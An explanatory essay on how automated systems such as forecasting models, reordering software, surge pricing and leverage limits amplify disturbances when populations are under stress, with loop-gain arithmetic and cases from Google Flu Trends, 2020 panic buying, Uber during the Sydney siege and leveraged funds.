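# How automated systems amplify failures when whole populations are under stress

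## How a stressed population and a machine can make each other worse

Automated systems set prices, order stock, trade shares, rank news, answer questions and drive taxis. Their builders tune them mostly on ordinary days, when millions of people do slightly different things at slightly different times and the differences roughly cancel out. A population is under stress when many people change their behaviour at the same time because of a shared fear, shock or loss of service. A storm warning or a rumour about a bank can cause this. The machines respond to the change, people respond to the machines, and sometimes each response makes the next one larger. This happened with trading programs in the US stock market during the Flash Crash of 2010, and something similar happened with robotaxis in San Francisco when too many of them needed help at once.

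Research on this subject is spread across different fields, with most of the mathematics coming from control engineers and much of the evidence about people from sociologists who study disasters.

### The loop

A hypothetical phone app tracks sales at every petrol pump in a city, estimates which stations will soon run dry, and alerts nearby drivers. One morning a rumour spreads that tanker crews will strike, and some people fill up early. The app detects the fast sales and sends alerts. Drivers who hadn't heard the rumour see the alerts and fill up too, which speeds up sales again and triggers more alerts.

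An engineering overview, *Research and Education Towards Smart and Sustainable World* (2020), divides any such arrangement into four blocks: an environment, sensing, decision making and acting. Here the drivers and pumps are the environment, the sales data are the sensing, the estimate is the decision and the alert is the action. ("Sensing" and "decision" are only engineers' words for taking a measurement and computing an output. The app has no idea why anyone is buying petrol.)

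```
people's behaviour --> sensing --> decision --> action
        ^                                         |
        |                                         |
        +-------------- people react <------------+
```

In a feedback loop, a system's output changes the input it receives next. Engineers call a system without this link open-loop. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes in its definition that a feedback loop can amplify or dampen the system's behaviour.

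An automated system's output can affect its later inputs in several ways. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on automated decisions and sorts the feedback loops by what the decision changes. A decision can change who uses the system. For example, people stop using a voice assistant that handles their accents badly, which leaves its makers with training data from everyone else. A decision can also change the people themselves, as when recommended articles shift a reader's opinions, or change only the data a system uses to measure them. It can change the outcome it was supposed to predict, since a lender who charges a risky borrower more interest makes default more likely. And it can change the data for the next version of the model, because lenders learn about repayment only from people who got loans. Loops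 that depend on retraining tend to be slow. In an emergency, the faster loops matter most, where the output changes who uses the system and what they do when they use it.

In the petrol story, the rumour is the trigger, which starts the disturbance, and the app is an amplifier, which makes it larger than the trigger alone would have. An amplifier can account for most of the size of a disturbance it did not start, as some arithmetic shows.

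### Loop gain

Loop gain, written g, is the size of one round's disturbance divided by the size of the previous round's. Suppose the rumour by itself sends 100 extra drivers to the pumps. If those 100 trigger alerts that bring in 50 more, g is 0.5. The 50 then bring in 25, the 25 bring in 12 or 13, and the surge dies out.

Call the first shock s, and suppose that g stays the same from round to round. The total effect T is then

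T = s + gs + g²s + g³s + …

Multiply both sides by g:

gT = gs + g²s + g³s + …

Subtract the second line from the first. Everything on the right cancels except s, so T − gT = s, and therefore

T = s/(1 − g).

| Gain g | Total effect | Share of the total due to later rounds | Rounds until a new round is under 1% of the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 × s | 50% | 7 |
| 0.8 | 5 × s | 80% | 21 |
| 0.95 | 20 × s | 95% | 90 |

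In this simple loop, the share of the damage that comes from the feedback equals g. The table also shows that the total becomes more sensitive to g as g approaches 1. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total from 2 to about 2.2 times the shock, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the total from 10 to 20 times the shock.

In the petrol example, g is the number of extra alerts set off by one extra tankful, multiplied by the number of extra tankfuls brought about by one alert. The programmers control the first number, but the second depends on how worried people are. Suppose g is 0.45 in a mildly nervous city, and then news of the strike doubles the share of drivers who act on an alert. This raises g to 0.9 without any change to the software, and the total goes from less than twice the shock to ten times the shock.

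At g = 1, each round is as big as the one before. The 100 drivers bring in 100 more, who bring in another 100, and the total grows by s every round without limit. When g is above 1, each round is bigger than the last. At g = 1.1, the size of a round doubles in a little over seven rounds. The formula gives a negative number when g is above 1 and doesn't apply, because the sum has no finite value.

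No feedback loop grows forever, because its gain falls as it uses up whatever feeds it. Drivers with full tanks cannot buy more fuel, buyers run out of money, servers run out of capacity, and people get bored. Engineers call this flattening of the response saturation. The loop can also be limited by a rule such as a circuit breaker, which automatically halts or slows activity that crosses a threshold. A loop that ends by itself can still do harm first, as when a rush on fuel stops only because all the pumps are empty.

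### Delay, and loops that change sign

Engineers call feedback positive when it enlarges a disturbance and negative when it shrinks one, without implying that either is good or bad. The sign of the feedback does not by itself determine whether a loop is stable. A loop with g at 0.8 enlarges a shock fivefold, but the shock still dies out. Saturation can also hold a loop that would otherwise run away, and Pagan and colleagues point out that engineers introduce such arrangements deliberately, for instance in signal amplifiers.

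Delay is the main reason negative feedback goes wrong. Suppose the app has a second feature that evens out queues. Every five minutes, it diverts four cars away from any station that has too many and four cars towards any that has too few. If a station has ten cars too many and the readings are live, the excess goes from 10 to 6, to 2, to −2, and then stays within two cars of the target.

If the readings arrive fifteen minutes late, the app keeps diverting cars after the queue has gone, because the queue is still in the data. It diverts 24 cars before it stops, which leaves the station 14 short. Each instruction looks like a correction on the data available, but the same error then repeats in the other direction, and the queue swings between 14 cars too few and 14 too many for as long as the rule runs.

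A slower positive loop can give people more time to notice a problem. With g = 1.1, as before, doubling takes seven rounds, so the people in charge have a week to notice if each round lasts a day, but only seven seconds if each lasts a second. Hammond and colleagues think speed distinguishes flash crashes from older runaway processes, since competition pushes firms towards trading agents that act much faster than their human overseers. They expect more instability wherever fast agents become more common.

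The same loop can also switch from easing a shortage to worsening it. On a quiet day, a driver who learns that a station is running low goes to a different one, which relieves the first station. During a strike scare, the same driver responds to the same alert by filling up immediately wherever petrol is left. Pagan and colleagues note that one system can be in positive or negative feedback depending on its operating regime. A company that tested its alerts only on quiet days would correctly find that they help on those days, but that finding would not apply to a scare.

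Feedback can also correct errors. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a recommender system initially underestimated how interested one group of users was in an item. The loop fed new, accurate observations back into the system, and the error disappeared.

### Why a record of calm days misleads

So far we have not explained what determines the size of the shock, s. When a population is under stress, s can be enormous even without feedback.

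If 10,000 people each have a 1% chance of making a request in a given hour, and each acts independently, the system gets about 100 requests an hour on average. The standard deviation is about 10 (the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), so the number of requests is nearly always between 70 and 130. An engineer who builds capacity for 150 requests an hour would expect, on these assumptions, to run short less than once in fifty years.

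Then a shared scare raises everyone's chance of making a request to 10%, and about 1,000 requests arrive in the hour. That is 90 standard deviations above the usual figure, but the usual standard deviation of 10 no longer applies. It measured the variation left over when people choose independently and their choices mostly cancel out. Now they are making a correlated response, in which many people or machines do the same thing at the same time for the same reason.

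A larger service's records are more misleading, because they look steadier even though a scare still multiplies the load by ten. With a million people, calm hours bring 10,000 requests, give or take about 100, so the variation falls from 10% of the load to 1%. A longer record may still not show the danger. If a scare strikes on average one hour in every thousand, a month of hourly logs has nearly an even chance of containing none.

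Machines can also act at the same time as each other. Hammond and colleagues describe how trading agents with similar strategies may all try to sell together when they read the same signal or closely related ones. A machine can also cause people to act at the same time. Drivers who would have heard the rumour at various times over two days all get the alert at 8.15.

Correlation and feedback are separate problems. A surge of 1,000 requests can overwhelm a service even if g is zero. But the fear that caused the surge usually also makes people quicker to react to whatever the machine does next, so s and g rise at the same time.

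For a system that learned from data, such a day is also a case of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. The most obvious shift is a number outside the range of the training set. A less obvious shift leaves the numbers looking normal but changes what they mean. Fast sales at a petrol station on a Friday used to mean a holiday weekend, with demand back to normal by Tuesday, but in a strike scare they mean that people expect the petrol to be gone by Tuesday. Hammond and colleagues name the actions and adaptations of other agents as a key source of distribution shift. In a closed loop, the model's own output is another source, because each round of alerts moves drivers further from the behaviour on which the app's forecasts are based.

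### What counts as a loop

Other failures, such as simple overload, can look like this loop from outside. If 1,000 people want a service that can handle 200, 800 of them wait. Overload becomes a loop only if the machine's response to the crowd, or its failure to respond, leads to more requests.

In a deliberate attack, somebody wants the failure, as when a vandal feeds the app false sales figures. Gaming is a middle case. Pagan and colleagues use "adversarial feedback loop" for cases in which people react strategically to a decision rule, such as loan applicants who open several credit lines to look more creditworthy. Gaming also creates a feedback loop, but it involves an intent to mislead that a frightened driver doesn't have.

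A model can also be wrong without any feedback. An app with a faulty sensor will report a full station as empty in quiet weeks and bad ones. If nobody acts on the alert, the mistake never comes back as input. Any of these can still trigger a real feedback loop, so finding a hacker or a broken sensor does not rule one out.

Deciding whether a machine made a failure worse requires comparing what happened with what would have happened had the machine not responded, or responded differently. Every case needs this comparison, but it is difficult because people also form loops with one another. Drivers, for example, notice queues and hear from neighbours. Suppose that word of mouth alone gives a gain of 0.5 and an app's alerts add 0.3. Without the app, an initial shock s produces a total of s/(1 − 0.5), or twice the shock. With it, the total is s/(1 − 0.8), or five times the shock. The app therefore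 adds three times the original shock, even though it contributes less to the gain than word of mouth does.

With the app but no word of mouth, the total is about 1.4 times the shock, so by the same reckoning the neighbours added about 3.6. The two contributions add up to more than the whole disturbance because the causes multiply each other. When that happens, there is no unique way to divide the blame, and a claim that an algorithm caused 60% of a crash means little until its author specifies what the world would look like without the algorithm.

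The "responded differently" half of the test is often more useful, because nobody will run a stock exchange or a supermarket chain without computers. The realistic comparison is with a slower rule, or one that limited its response when its readings went far outside the normal range. The test can also favour the machine. For example, an app that directed drivers to stations that still had fuel might have shortened the queues.

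Evidence about what would have happened without the machine's response varies widely in quality. The best comes from comparing people or places that got the response with similar ones that did not. Simulations are weaker evidence because they depend on their makers' guesses about how people react. The fact that the machine was running when things went wrong is almost no evidence that it made them worse.

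### Whether crowds panic

Sociologists have looked for mass panic for decades and mostly failed to find it. Yet the word "panic" appears in almost every account of these events, usually implying that frightened people lose their reason, that their fear spreads from person to person, and that they trample one another.

Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, reviewed the evidence from disasters and reported that panic flight is very rare, usually involves a handful of people and does not last long. Two of his cases concern broadcasts. When an American radio play about an invasion from Mars aired in 1938, only about 12% of the audience thought it might be news, and the stories of crowds fleeing came from sensational press reports. Decades later, a Swedish station broadcast a fictitious news programme about a nuclear accident, and within an hour other media were reporting widespread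 panic. A systematic survey found that fewer than 10% of listeners had believed the programme, fewer than 1% had reacted in any way, and nobody had fled.

Evidence from real danger also suggests that people look for their companions rather than save only themselves. *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters* (Aguirre, 2025) describes the 2003 fire at the Station nightclub in Rhode Island, which killed 100 of the 465 people inside. Survivors said that they had not panicked but that people around them had. Yet the state's chief medical officer said the bodies had no marks of blows or struggle. People who had come in larger groups were more likely to die, probably because they spent time looking for one another in the smoke.

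There are exceptions. Aguirre also cites a researcher who was in the Tower of London when a bomb exploded there in 1974, and who reported that twenty people panicked and another twenty acted in confusion. Drury (2025), in *The Psychology of Crowd Behaviour*, accepts that some evacuations, or some stages of them, turn competitive. He argues that strangers help each other when they come to see themselves as sharing a fate, and compete more when they don't. In a virtual-reality evacuation, participants with little sense of shared identity were more likely to push.

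Nearly all this research concerns people in the same physical danger in the same place, and Quarantelli explicitly excluded financial panics. Someone alone with a banking app cannot see the other customers or help them. The findings therefore give good reason to doubt that fear makes people irrational, but much weaker reason to expect people on their phones to show the solidarity of people in a burning building.

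Drury, Carter and colleagues (2019), in *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, observe that outsiders often judge behaviour to be "panic" afterwards, using information that the people involved did not have. They also describe how officials withhold information because they fear public panic. Yet Drury notes that in many emergencies the main risk is that people react too late, and that people stop listening when they suspect officials are hiding something.

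A population can fail collectively without anyone panicking. Suppose an extra packet of pasta costs a shopper the equivalent of £1, including the cupboard space it takes up, and going without would be as bad as losing £20. Buying the packet then makes sense once the chance of empty shelves exceeds 5%, whether the shortage would come from a broken supply chain or purely from other shoppers making the same calculation. Each packet sold also makes empty shelves more likely for everyone else.

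British shoppers behaved much like this in March 2020. *Preparing for a pandemic* (O'Connell, de Paula and Smith, 2021) uses barcode records from about 17,000 households to reconstruct the weeks before the first national lockdown. Spending on staples such as pasta, rice and tinned food peaked on 14 March at more than 80% above the same day a year earlier. Many more households than usual each bought a little, and the amount per trip rose only slightly, though newspapers blamed a greedy few. Across the affected categories, households in the highest socio-economic group increased their purchases by 54% and those in the lowest by 33%, which suggests that spare cash and cupboard space drove the buying much more than hysteria did.

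## Forecasting, ordering and pricing systems when demand is driven by fear

Frightened people often do ordinary things for new reasons. They look up flu symptoms when they are well, or order a taxi because there is a gunman in the next street. In the data, this looks like a rise in ordinary demand, and software trained on data from calm periods treats it as one.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels in the United States from Google searches. It was designed to estimate the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public-health agency, publishes that figure, usually about two weeks late. Search data is available immediately, so an accurate estimate would have given doctors some warning.

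Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points and kept the terms that matched best. With so many candidates and so few points, some terms were bound to match only because they were popular in winter. The engineers had to throw out searches about high-school basketball, for example. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which was not confined to winter, and Google revised the system that year.

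News can make a model like this overestimate flu even if every search term in it is about flu, because healthy people so outnumber the sick that a little worry among them can add a large share of the searches. Suppose that 20,000 people in a city of a million have flu and half of them look up their symptoms, which makes 10,000 searches. A model fitted in ordinary winters would count two sick people for each search. Then a celebrity dies of flu, and 1% of the 980,000 healthy people look up symptoms too. The number of searches nearly doubles, to 19,800, and the estimate rises to 39,600 sick people, though nobody else has fallen ill.

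The revised version of Google Flu Trends gave estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to the start of September 2013. Its estimates were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season and more than double the CDC's figure in early 2013. Its average error was more than 50% larger than that of a simple projection from the CDC's own delayed reports, though combining the two was more accurate than using either alone.

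Google's changes to its search engine are a likelier cause of Google Flu Trends' overestimates than the usual explanation at the time, which was that alarming news coverage in the winter of 2012–13 had led healthy people to search for flu. The coverage may have contributed, but it can't explain two years of overestimates, and earlier flu scares had not caused such large errors. In June 2011 Google reported that it had started to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms like "fever" and "cough". Somebody with a cough could then end up searching for flu treatments because Google had suggested flu. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, did rise and fall with the system's errors, but the evidence is circumstantial because Google never published the 45 search terms the system used.

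Google Flu Trends shows that a model can easily count interest in an illness as illness, but it is weaker evidence about fear than people often assume.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast of a petrol shortage can help to cause the shortage. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. Google Flu Trends' predictions were not performative, because nobody caught flu as a result of them.

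Companies usually deal with changing behaviour by fitting a model to recent data, using it, then collecting new data and fitting it again. If the model influences the data, each round of training fits it to behaviour that the previous round changed. Perdomo and colleagues found that whether this retraining settles down depends on three quantities involving the model's loss, the measure of error that training tries to minimise.

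- Sensitivity, ε, is a limit on how far the data move when the model's settings change by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the least work it would take to turn one into the other, as if they were piles of earth.
- Smoothness, β, is a limit on how abruptly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the settings change a little. (A smooth loss has a small β.)
- Strong convexity, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards, like the sides of a bowl. In a steep bowl, a small change in the data hardly moves the lowest point. In a nearly flat one, the same change can move it a long way.

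Under the theorem, when each of two versions of a model is retrained on the data it produces, the new versions are at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the old ones. This factor is therefore an upper limit on the loop gain of retraining. If ε is less than γ/β, the factor is below 1, and repeated retraining converges on a single stable model.

Suppose a shop would sell 100 packs of pasta a day without a sign, but it puts up a "selling fast" sign whose size depends on its forecast, and each pack in the forecast adds ε packs to sales. When the model is a single number and the loss is the squared error, β and γ are equal, so retraining settles if ε is below 1. With ε at 0.5, a first forecast of 100 leads to sales of 150, a forecast of 150 leads to sales of 175, and sales approach 200. In general, they approach 100/(1 − ε), which is the same formula as for the total effect of a feedback loop.

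At 200 the forecast is exactly right, and retraining changes nothing. But half of the sales happen only because of the forecast. Anyone who checked the model the normal way, by comparing its forecasts with actual sales, would conclude it was excellent.

If ε is at or above γ/β, retraining is no longer guaranteed to settle, though some systems still do. With ε at 1.1 in the pasta example, the forecasts grow every round until something runs out. Other systems swing back and forth. Suppose a supermarket publishes a crowding forecast between 0 (empty) and 1 (packed). If the forecast is a half or more, everybody stays away, and if it is lower, everybody comes. A forecast of 1 produces an empty shop, so the retrained model forecasts 0, which produces a packed shop, and the cycle repeats forever. Perdomo and colleagues use the same arithmetic, though not the supermarket example, to show that a stable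 model may not exist.

Later papers extend the result. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that γ/β is also the exact threshold for models that adjust in small steps instead of retraining from scratch. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) gives conditions under which retraining converges for neural networks, whose loss usually isn't bowl-shaped.

The theory's most important assumption here is that the same model always produces the same data, which fails when the public is frightened. A "selling fast" sign that brings in a few extra customers in a normal June might bring in a crowd in the first weeks of a pandemic. If ε rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the level at which sales would settle rises from 200 packs to 2,000. But retraining takes time, and a scare that lasts a week may be over before the model has been retrained more than once or twice.

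### How automatic reordering enlarges a spike

Ordering software can go through the feedback loop much faster than a model that needs retraining, because its forecast changes every day. A common rule averages the last few days' sales, multiplies the average by the number of days a delivery takes, and orders enough to bring the stock (including deliveries already on the way) up to that figure. Real systems add a safety margin, which the following example ignores.

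The shop sells 100 packs a day, averages its sales over the last four days and waits two days for a delivery. A scare doubles its sales for four days. Customers then have full cupboards, so they buy only 80 packs a day for the next four days before returning to normal.

| Period | Packs sold per day | Forecast at the end of the period | Packs ordered per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scare | 100 | 100 | 100 |
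| Days 1–4 | 200 | 200 | 250 |
| Days 5–8 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Days 9–12 | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| After that | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the first day of the scare, the forecast rises from 100 to 125, because one of the four days in the average is now 200. The target stock is twice the forecast, so it rises by 50. The shop orders 200 packs to replace the ones it sold and 50 more to build up its stock. When sales drop, the same rule lowers the target, and the shop orders almost nothing while it sells the extra stock. A manufacturer who saw only the orders would think demand had risen to two and a half times its usual level and then collapsed.

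This growth in variability between the shop and the factory is the bullwhip effect. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, measured its size for a single retailer and a single manufacturer, with forecasting and delivery times as the causes. If L is the lead time (how long a delivery takes) and p is the number of periods in the average, then

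variance of orders / variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

The right-hand side follows from the ordering rule. Each order equals (1 + L/p) times the latest day's sales, minus L/p times the sales of the day that just dropped out of the average. If sales on different days are independent and equally variable, the variance of the order equals the variance of sales multiplied by (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)², which expands to the formula. The true ratio can be higher because the safety margin also changes.

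With L = 2 and p = 4, as in the example, the bound is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. Variance is in squared units, so the typical swing in orders is about √2.5, or 1.6, times the typical swing in sales.

Averaging over 28 days instead of four makes the orders steadier, lowering the bound to about 1.15, but the shop then takes weeks to respond fully to a real change in demand. Adding links to the supply chain increases the variance. If a wholesaler applied the four-day rule to the shop's orders, its own orders would have about 7.4 times the variance of the shoppers' demand. If it could see the shop's sales and forecast from those instead, the figure would fall only to 5.

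The ratio of 2.5 applies to ordinary days, when one day's sales are little help in predicting the next day's. During a scare, one day of high sales follows another, which tends to make the ratio smaller even though the swings are far larger.

Now suppose the customers in the example also react to empty shelves. The manufacturer can deliver only 150 packs a day, so the shelves are empty by the afternoon, and customers who find them empty come earlier the next day and buy more. *Innovation Strategies of the Spanish Agri-Food Sector* describes this as a vicious circle, in which disruption leads to more panic buying. This second surge goes into the sales data, and the next forecast rises again.

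It's harder to say how much the software worsened the shortages. If customers want 200 packs of pasta and the shop receives 150, it will run out however many it ordered. Larger orders matter if other shops are competing for the same pasta, especially if the manufacturer shares it out in proportion to orders, because the shop whose software increases orders the most then gets stock that another shop needs. The software can also underestimate demand. Tills don't record what customers wanted but couldn't find, so a program that treats sales as demand will lower its forecast once the shelves are empty.

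### What forecasting systems did in 2020

Shops in many other countries had rushes on staples like the one in Britain in March 2020. There is good evidence that forecasting systems went wrong at the time, but much less evidence that automatic ordering made the shortages worse.

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company whose workers collect customers' orders from other companies' shops, uses a model to predict whether each item will be on the shelf. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that, starting in mid-March, the model's measured accuracy fell from 93% to 61%. Customers had started to clear out goods they used to buy only occasionally, such as toilet paper, but the model's predictions were still based on the old buying patterns.

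Instacart's engineers gave up quantity of data for freshness, cutting the training data from several weeks to ten days at most, and updated the predictions every hour instead of every three hours. By June the measure was back to about 85%. In an ordering system, using a shorter period of data would also increase the bullwhip effect. With a two-day lead time, shortening the average from 28 days to ten raises the bullwhip bound from about 1.15 to 1.48. Instacart's model didn't have this problem because it doesn't place orders with suppliers.

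People also had to step in where the model was too slow. Instacart later explained that its models adapt slowly to abrupt shifts because they need many observations. In the meantime, staff change the minimum probability of being in stock that an item needs before the app offers it. Raising this threshold disappoints fewer customers but also hides some items that are on the shelf. Instacart also let shops set a maximum quantity per customer in the app, and came to track these limits for more than 25,000 stores. Purchase limits act directly on the loop by restricting how much a worried customer can buy, which leaves more for the next one.

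Later crises produced smaller versions of the same problem. Instacart lists floods in New York and shortages of baby formula and tampons, and says that orders cancelled for lack of stock jumped each time. The company also tested "low stock" labels and saw fewer baskets with scarce goods in them. The test took place in normal times, so frightened shoppers might respond differently and rush to buy the last packs.

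Elsewhere the evidence is mostly managers' own reports. In late April 2020 the University of Warwick and Blue Yonder, which sells supply-chain software, surveyed 105 retailers in Europe, Asia and the Americas. According to *New study provides insights into how retailers have responded to COVID-19* (2020), 58% needed a high degree of manual intervention to cope with the swings in supply and demand, though they also thought their processes and systems had been effective. Sixty-one per cent had used stock as a buffer. Blue Yonder concluded that retailers should invest in more automation, but the need for manual intervention could also support other conclusions.

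There are anecdotes of ordering systems failing. ScienceAlert repeats a report of an online retailer whose AI was ordering stock that no longer matched what was selling. RetailWire, a trade publication, asked whether replenishment software would treat the run on toilet paper as a lasting trend and raise orders just as demand fell, as the rule in the table does. This was a reasonable concern, but RetailWire didn't measure whether it happened.

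*Review on Panic Buying Behavior during Pandemics* finds that researchers have seldom checked their quantitative models of panic demand against data. Proposed remedies call for similar caution. *Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (2023) recommends software that detects unusual demand before a full wave of panic buying arrives, and cites a study in which a planning tool could increase access to essential products by about 57%. That estimate depends on many assumptions about how shoppers behave.

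A comparison between shops that left their ordering software alone and similar shops that overrode it would settle whether the software amplified the spike in demand. Without one, the fairest reading is that households caused the spike, the forecasts responded badly, and the software probably passed a distorted version of it up the supply chain. Many food supply chains still coped surprisingly well, partly because people took only days to change how they worked.

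### Surge pricing

Ride-hailing companies built a feedback loop to damp demand. When an area has too few free drivers for the people who want rides, Uber's software multiplies the standard fare. The passenger has to accept the multiplier before the request goes out. The higher fare puts off some passengers and attracts some drivers, the shortage eases, and the multiplier comes down.

*Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2017) describes a positive feedback loop that ride-hailing can enter without such a brake. When demand is very high, the few free cars are scattered thinly over the city, so the app sends drivers a long way to reach their passengers. A driver who spends fifteen minutes reaching a pickup carries no one in that time, so fewer cars are available and the next pickup is even further away. Drivers also earn less and go home. In data from Manhattan,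 cancellations and waiting times jumped when the conditions for this failure in the paper's model were met.

Knoepfle worked for Uber, but the paper discusses other ways to stop the loop. The company could refuse some requests, which makes the service unreliable. Or it could match passengers only with cars nearby, which leaves people queuing without knowing how long they will wait.

How well surge pricing works depends on whether drivers respond. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, compares a sold-out concert at Madison Square Garden in New York in March 2015 with the previous New Year's Eve, when a fault switched off surge pricing across the city for 26 minutes. After the concert, four times as many people as usual opened the app, the multiplier went as high as 1.8, and the number of drivers in the area rose to as much as twice its earlier level. The average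 wait was 2.6 minutes. During the New Year's Eve fault, the multiplier dropped from 2.7 to 1, waits went up to 8 minutes and a quarter of requests went unfilled.

Two of the three researchers worked for Uber, and they admit they can't show that the higher fare brought the extra drivers to the concert, since drivers may simply have known when it would end. The New Year's Eve fault is a better experiment because it struck more or less at random. But it also wiped out the data on drivers, so it can't show how many the surge had been attracting, only what happens when higher fares don't hold demand back.

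Another fault provides better evidence on drivers, because it temporarily removed the map of high-fare areas for some Uber drivers in ten cities but not for others. *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners* finds that seeing the map explains between 10% and 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves. These drivers were already working. A comparison of Chinese cities, which its researchers describe in the South China Morning Post's *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?*, found that surge pricing also brought more people out to drive. It increased the number of drivers by 20% and total revenue by 13.7%, though the average driver's share of the revenue fell by about 5%.

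Supply can also become unstable. *Iterative Network Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms* (2023) mentions research on cycles of volatile driver supply when a platform switches between just two prices. Drivers take time to arrive, so this is presumably another case of delayed corrections causing instability.

None of these measurements comes from an emergency. A driver who would cross town for 1.8 times the fare after a pop concert may not do it during a shooting, and the police may not let them through. If drivers don't come, the higher price can only match demand to supply by making riders give up.

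### The Sydney siege and the emergency caps

On 15 December 2014 a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney, and people working nearby rushed to leave. CNN Money (2014) reported that Uber fares had quadrupled. A trip to the airport that normally cost about A$60 could cost up to A$185, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber in damage control after Sydney siege price hike*. Uber tweeted that fares had gone up to encourage more drivers to come and pick people up, which accurately described the system's design, but the public hated it.

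Uber backed down within an hour of that message, according to The Conversation's *How does Uber's surge pricing work and how ethical is it?* It offered free rides out of the area and refunded the higher fares. In *An Apology*, published eight days later, Curran (2014) gave the company's explanation that the increase was automatic and that failing to stop it immediately was "the wrong decision". The software used only the balance of requests and cars, which is much the same during a siege as at the end of a concert.

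The economic defence of surge pricing is that it gives rides to the people who value them most. Hall and colleagues treat willingness to pay as evidence of how much a passenger values the ride, but it also depends on how much money the passenger has. An office cleaner with no other way home may need the ride more than a banker does and still be the one priced out. Waiting half an hour after a concert is an annoyance, but waiting near a gunman may be dangerous.

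Castillo (2025), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, partly answers the objection for normal times. Using Uber's data, he estimates that passengers at all income levels are better off with surge pricing than with one uniform fare, and that their total gain equals 3.57% of the company's gross revenue. Without surge pricing, fares would be lower at peak times but higher the rest of the time, and most people travel at both. This argument depends on averaging over many trips, so it does little for somebody caught in one siege.

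Limits on emergency fares had begun before Sydney. Uber had faced criticism when its prices doubled during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and in July 2014 it made a deal with New York's attorney general. *NY reaches price limit deal with car service Uber* (2014) reports that during an "abnormal disruption" of the market, fares must stay within the range of the previous 60 days, excluding the three highest prices. If the highest multipliers in that period were 4.5, 4, 3.5 and 3, the cap would be 3. The deal rested on a price-gouging law from the 1970s. Uber also agreed to announce a policy for the whole United States, but nobody applied a cap in Sydney.

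When a blizzard approached New York in January 2015, Uber capped its surge multiplier at 2.8, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber, learning from Sandy, caps surge pricing during blizzard*. That was slightly above the 2.7 passengers had faced on New Year's Eve just before the fault, so the cap kept the usual range and cut off only the extremes. This seems a sensible compromise, because without surge pricing people would get cars by luck and persistence, and the wild goose chase would be a further risk. A company could also pay drivers the high rate, charge passengers the normal one and cover the difference itself. That would keep the incentive for drivers but remove the restraint on demand.

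All of these limits depend on someone noticing an emergency, and attacks, unlike blizzards, aren't forecast. During the London Bridge attack in June 2017, automatic surge pricing stayed on until Uber suspended it, nearly an hour after the attack began. The company promised refunds (Fortune, 2017). *Uber and Lyft halt surge pricing after New York City shooting* (Davalos, 2022) reports that after a shooting on the Brooklyn subway in April 2022, both companies' algorithms raised fares before the companies switched surge pricing off in the area.

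In 2023, after a breakdown stopped Sydney's trains in March, the state of New South Wales tried to shorten that delay. Under the agreement described in the NSW Government's *The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement*, Uber's security staff have a direct contact in the state's transport control centre, and the company limits surge pricing until other transport is in place and demand has fallen. The agreement still allows some surge pricing because the government wanted to give drivers a reason to come.

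## How automatic risk limits turn losses into forced sales

Surge pricing usually shrinks the shortage that caused it, because a higher taxi fare makes some passengers give up. Similarly, a lower price in a financial market normally attracts buyers, which limits the fall. But when investors have borrowed to buy an asset, a lower price can force some of them to sell, whatever they think the asset is worth, and their sales can push the price down further.

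### The arithmetic of a leveraged fund

Leverage is the value of an investor's assets divided by the investor's own money in them. Suppose a fund holds assets of 100, 20 bought with its own money and 80 with borrowed money, so its leverage is 5. If prices fall by 2%, the assets are worth 98. The fund still owes 80, so its own money, or equity, has dropped to 18, and its leverage has risen to about 5.4. If its rules cap leverage at 5, it can now hold only 5 × 18 = 90, so it has to sell 8 of its assets to repay some of the debt.

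Large sales push the price down, because the seller uses up the best bids first and then has to accept worse ones. This is price impact. If each unit sold lowers the price by 0.1%, selling 8 lowers it by another 0.8%. The second fall is 0.4 times the size of the first, so the loop gain, g, is 0.4, and the total fall is 2/(1 − 0.4), or about 3.3%. (The exact figure is nearer 3.2%, because the fund is smaller in each round and has less to sell.)

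The same reasoning works for any leverage L. If prices fall by a fraction x, a fund with assets A loses xA, and so does its equity. To get back to its old leverage it must shrink its assets by L times that loss. The fall in prices has already done part of the shrinking, so it sells the remaining (L − 1)xA. If selling 1% of the fund's assets lowers the price by m per cent, then

g = m(L − 1).

| Leverage | g if m = 0.1 | Total fall after a 2% shock | g if m = 0.25 | Total fall after a 2% shock |
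|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.25 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2.5% | 0.5 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 3.3% | 1 | no limit |
| 11 | 1 | no limit | 2.5 | no limit |

"No limit" means the fall continues until the fund has nothing left to sell or somebody with cash decides the asset is cheap. The table also shows that a fund can get into trouble without borrowing more. At a leverage of 5, the gain rises from 0.4 to 1 if the market becomes two and a half times as sensitive to sales. That can happen because buyers withdraw, or because many other funds hold the same assets under the same rule and so act like one much bigger fund.

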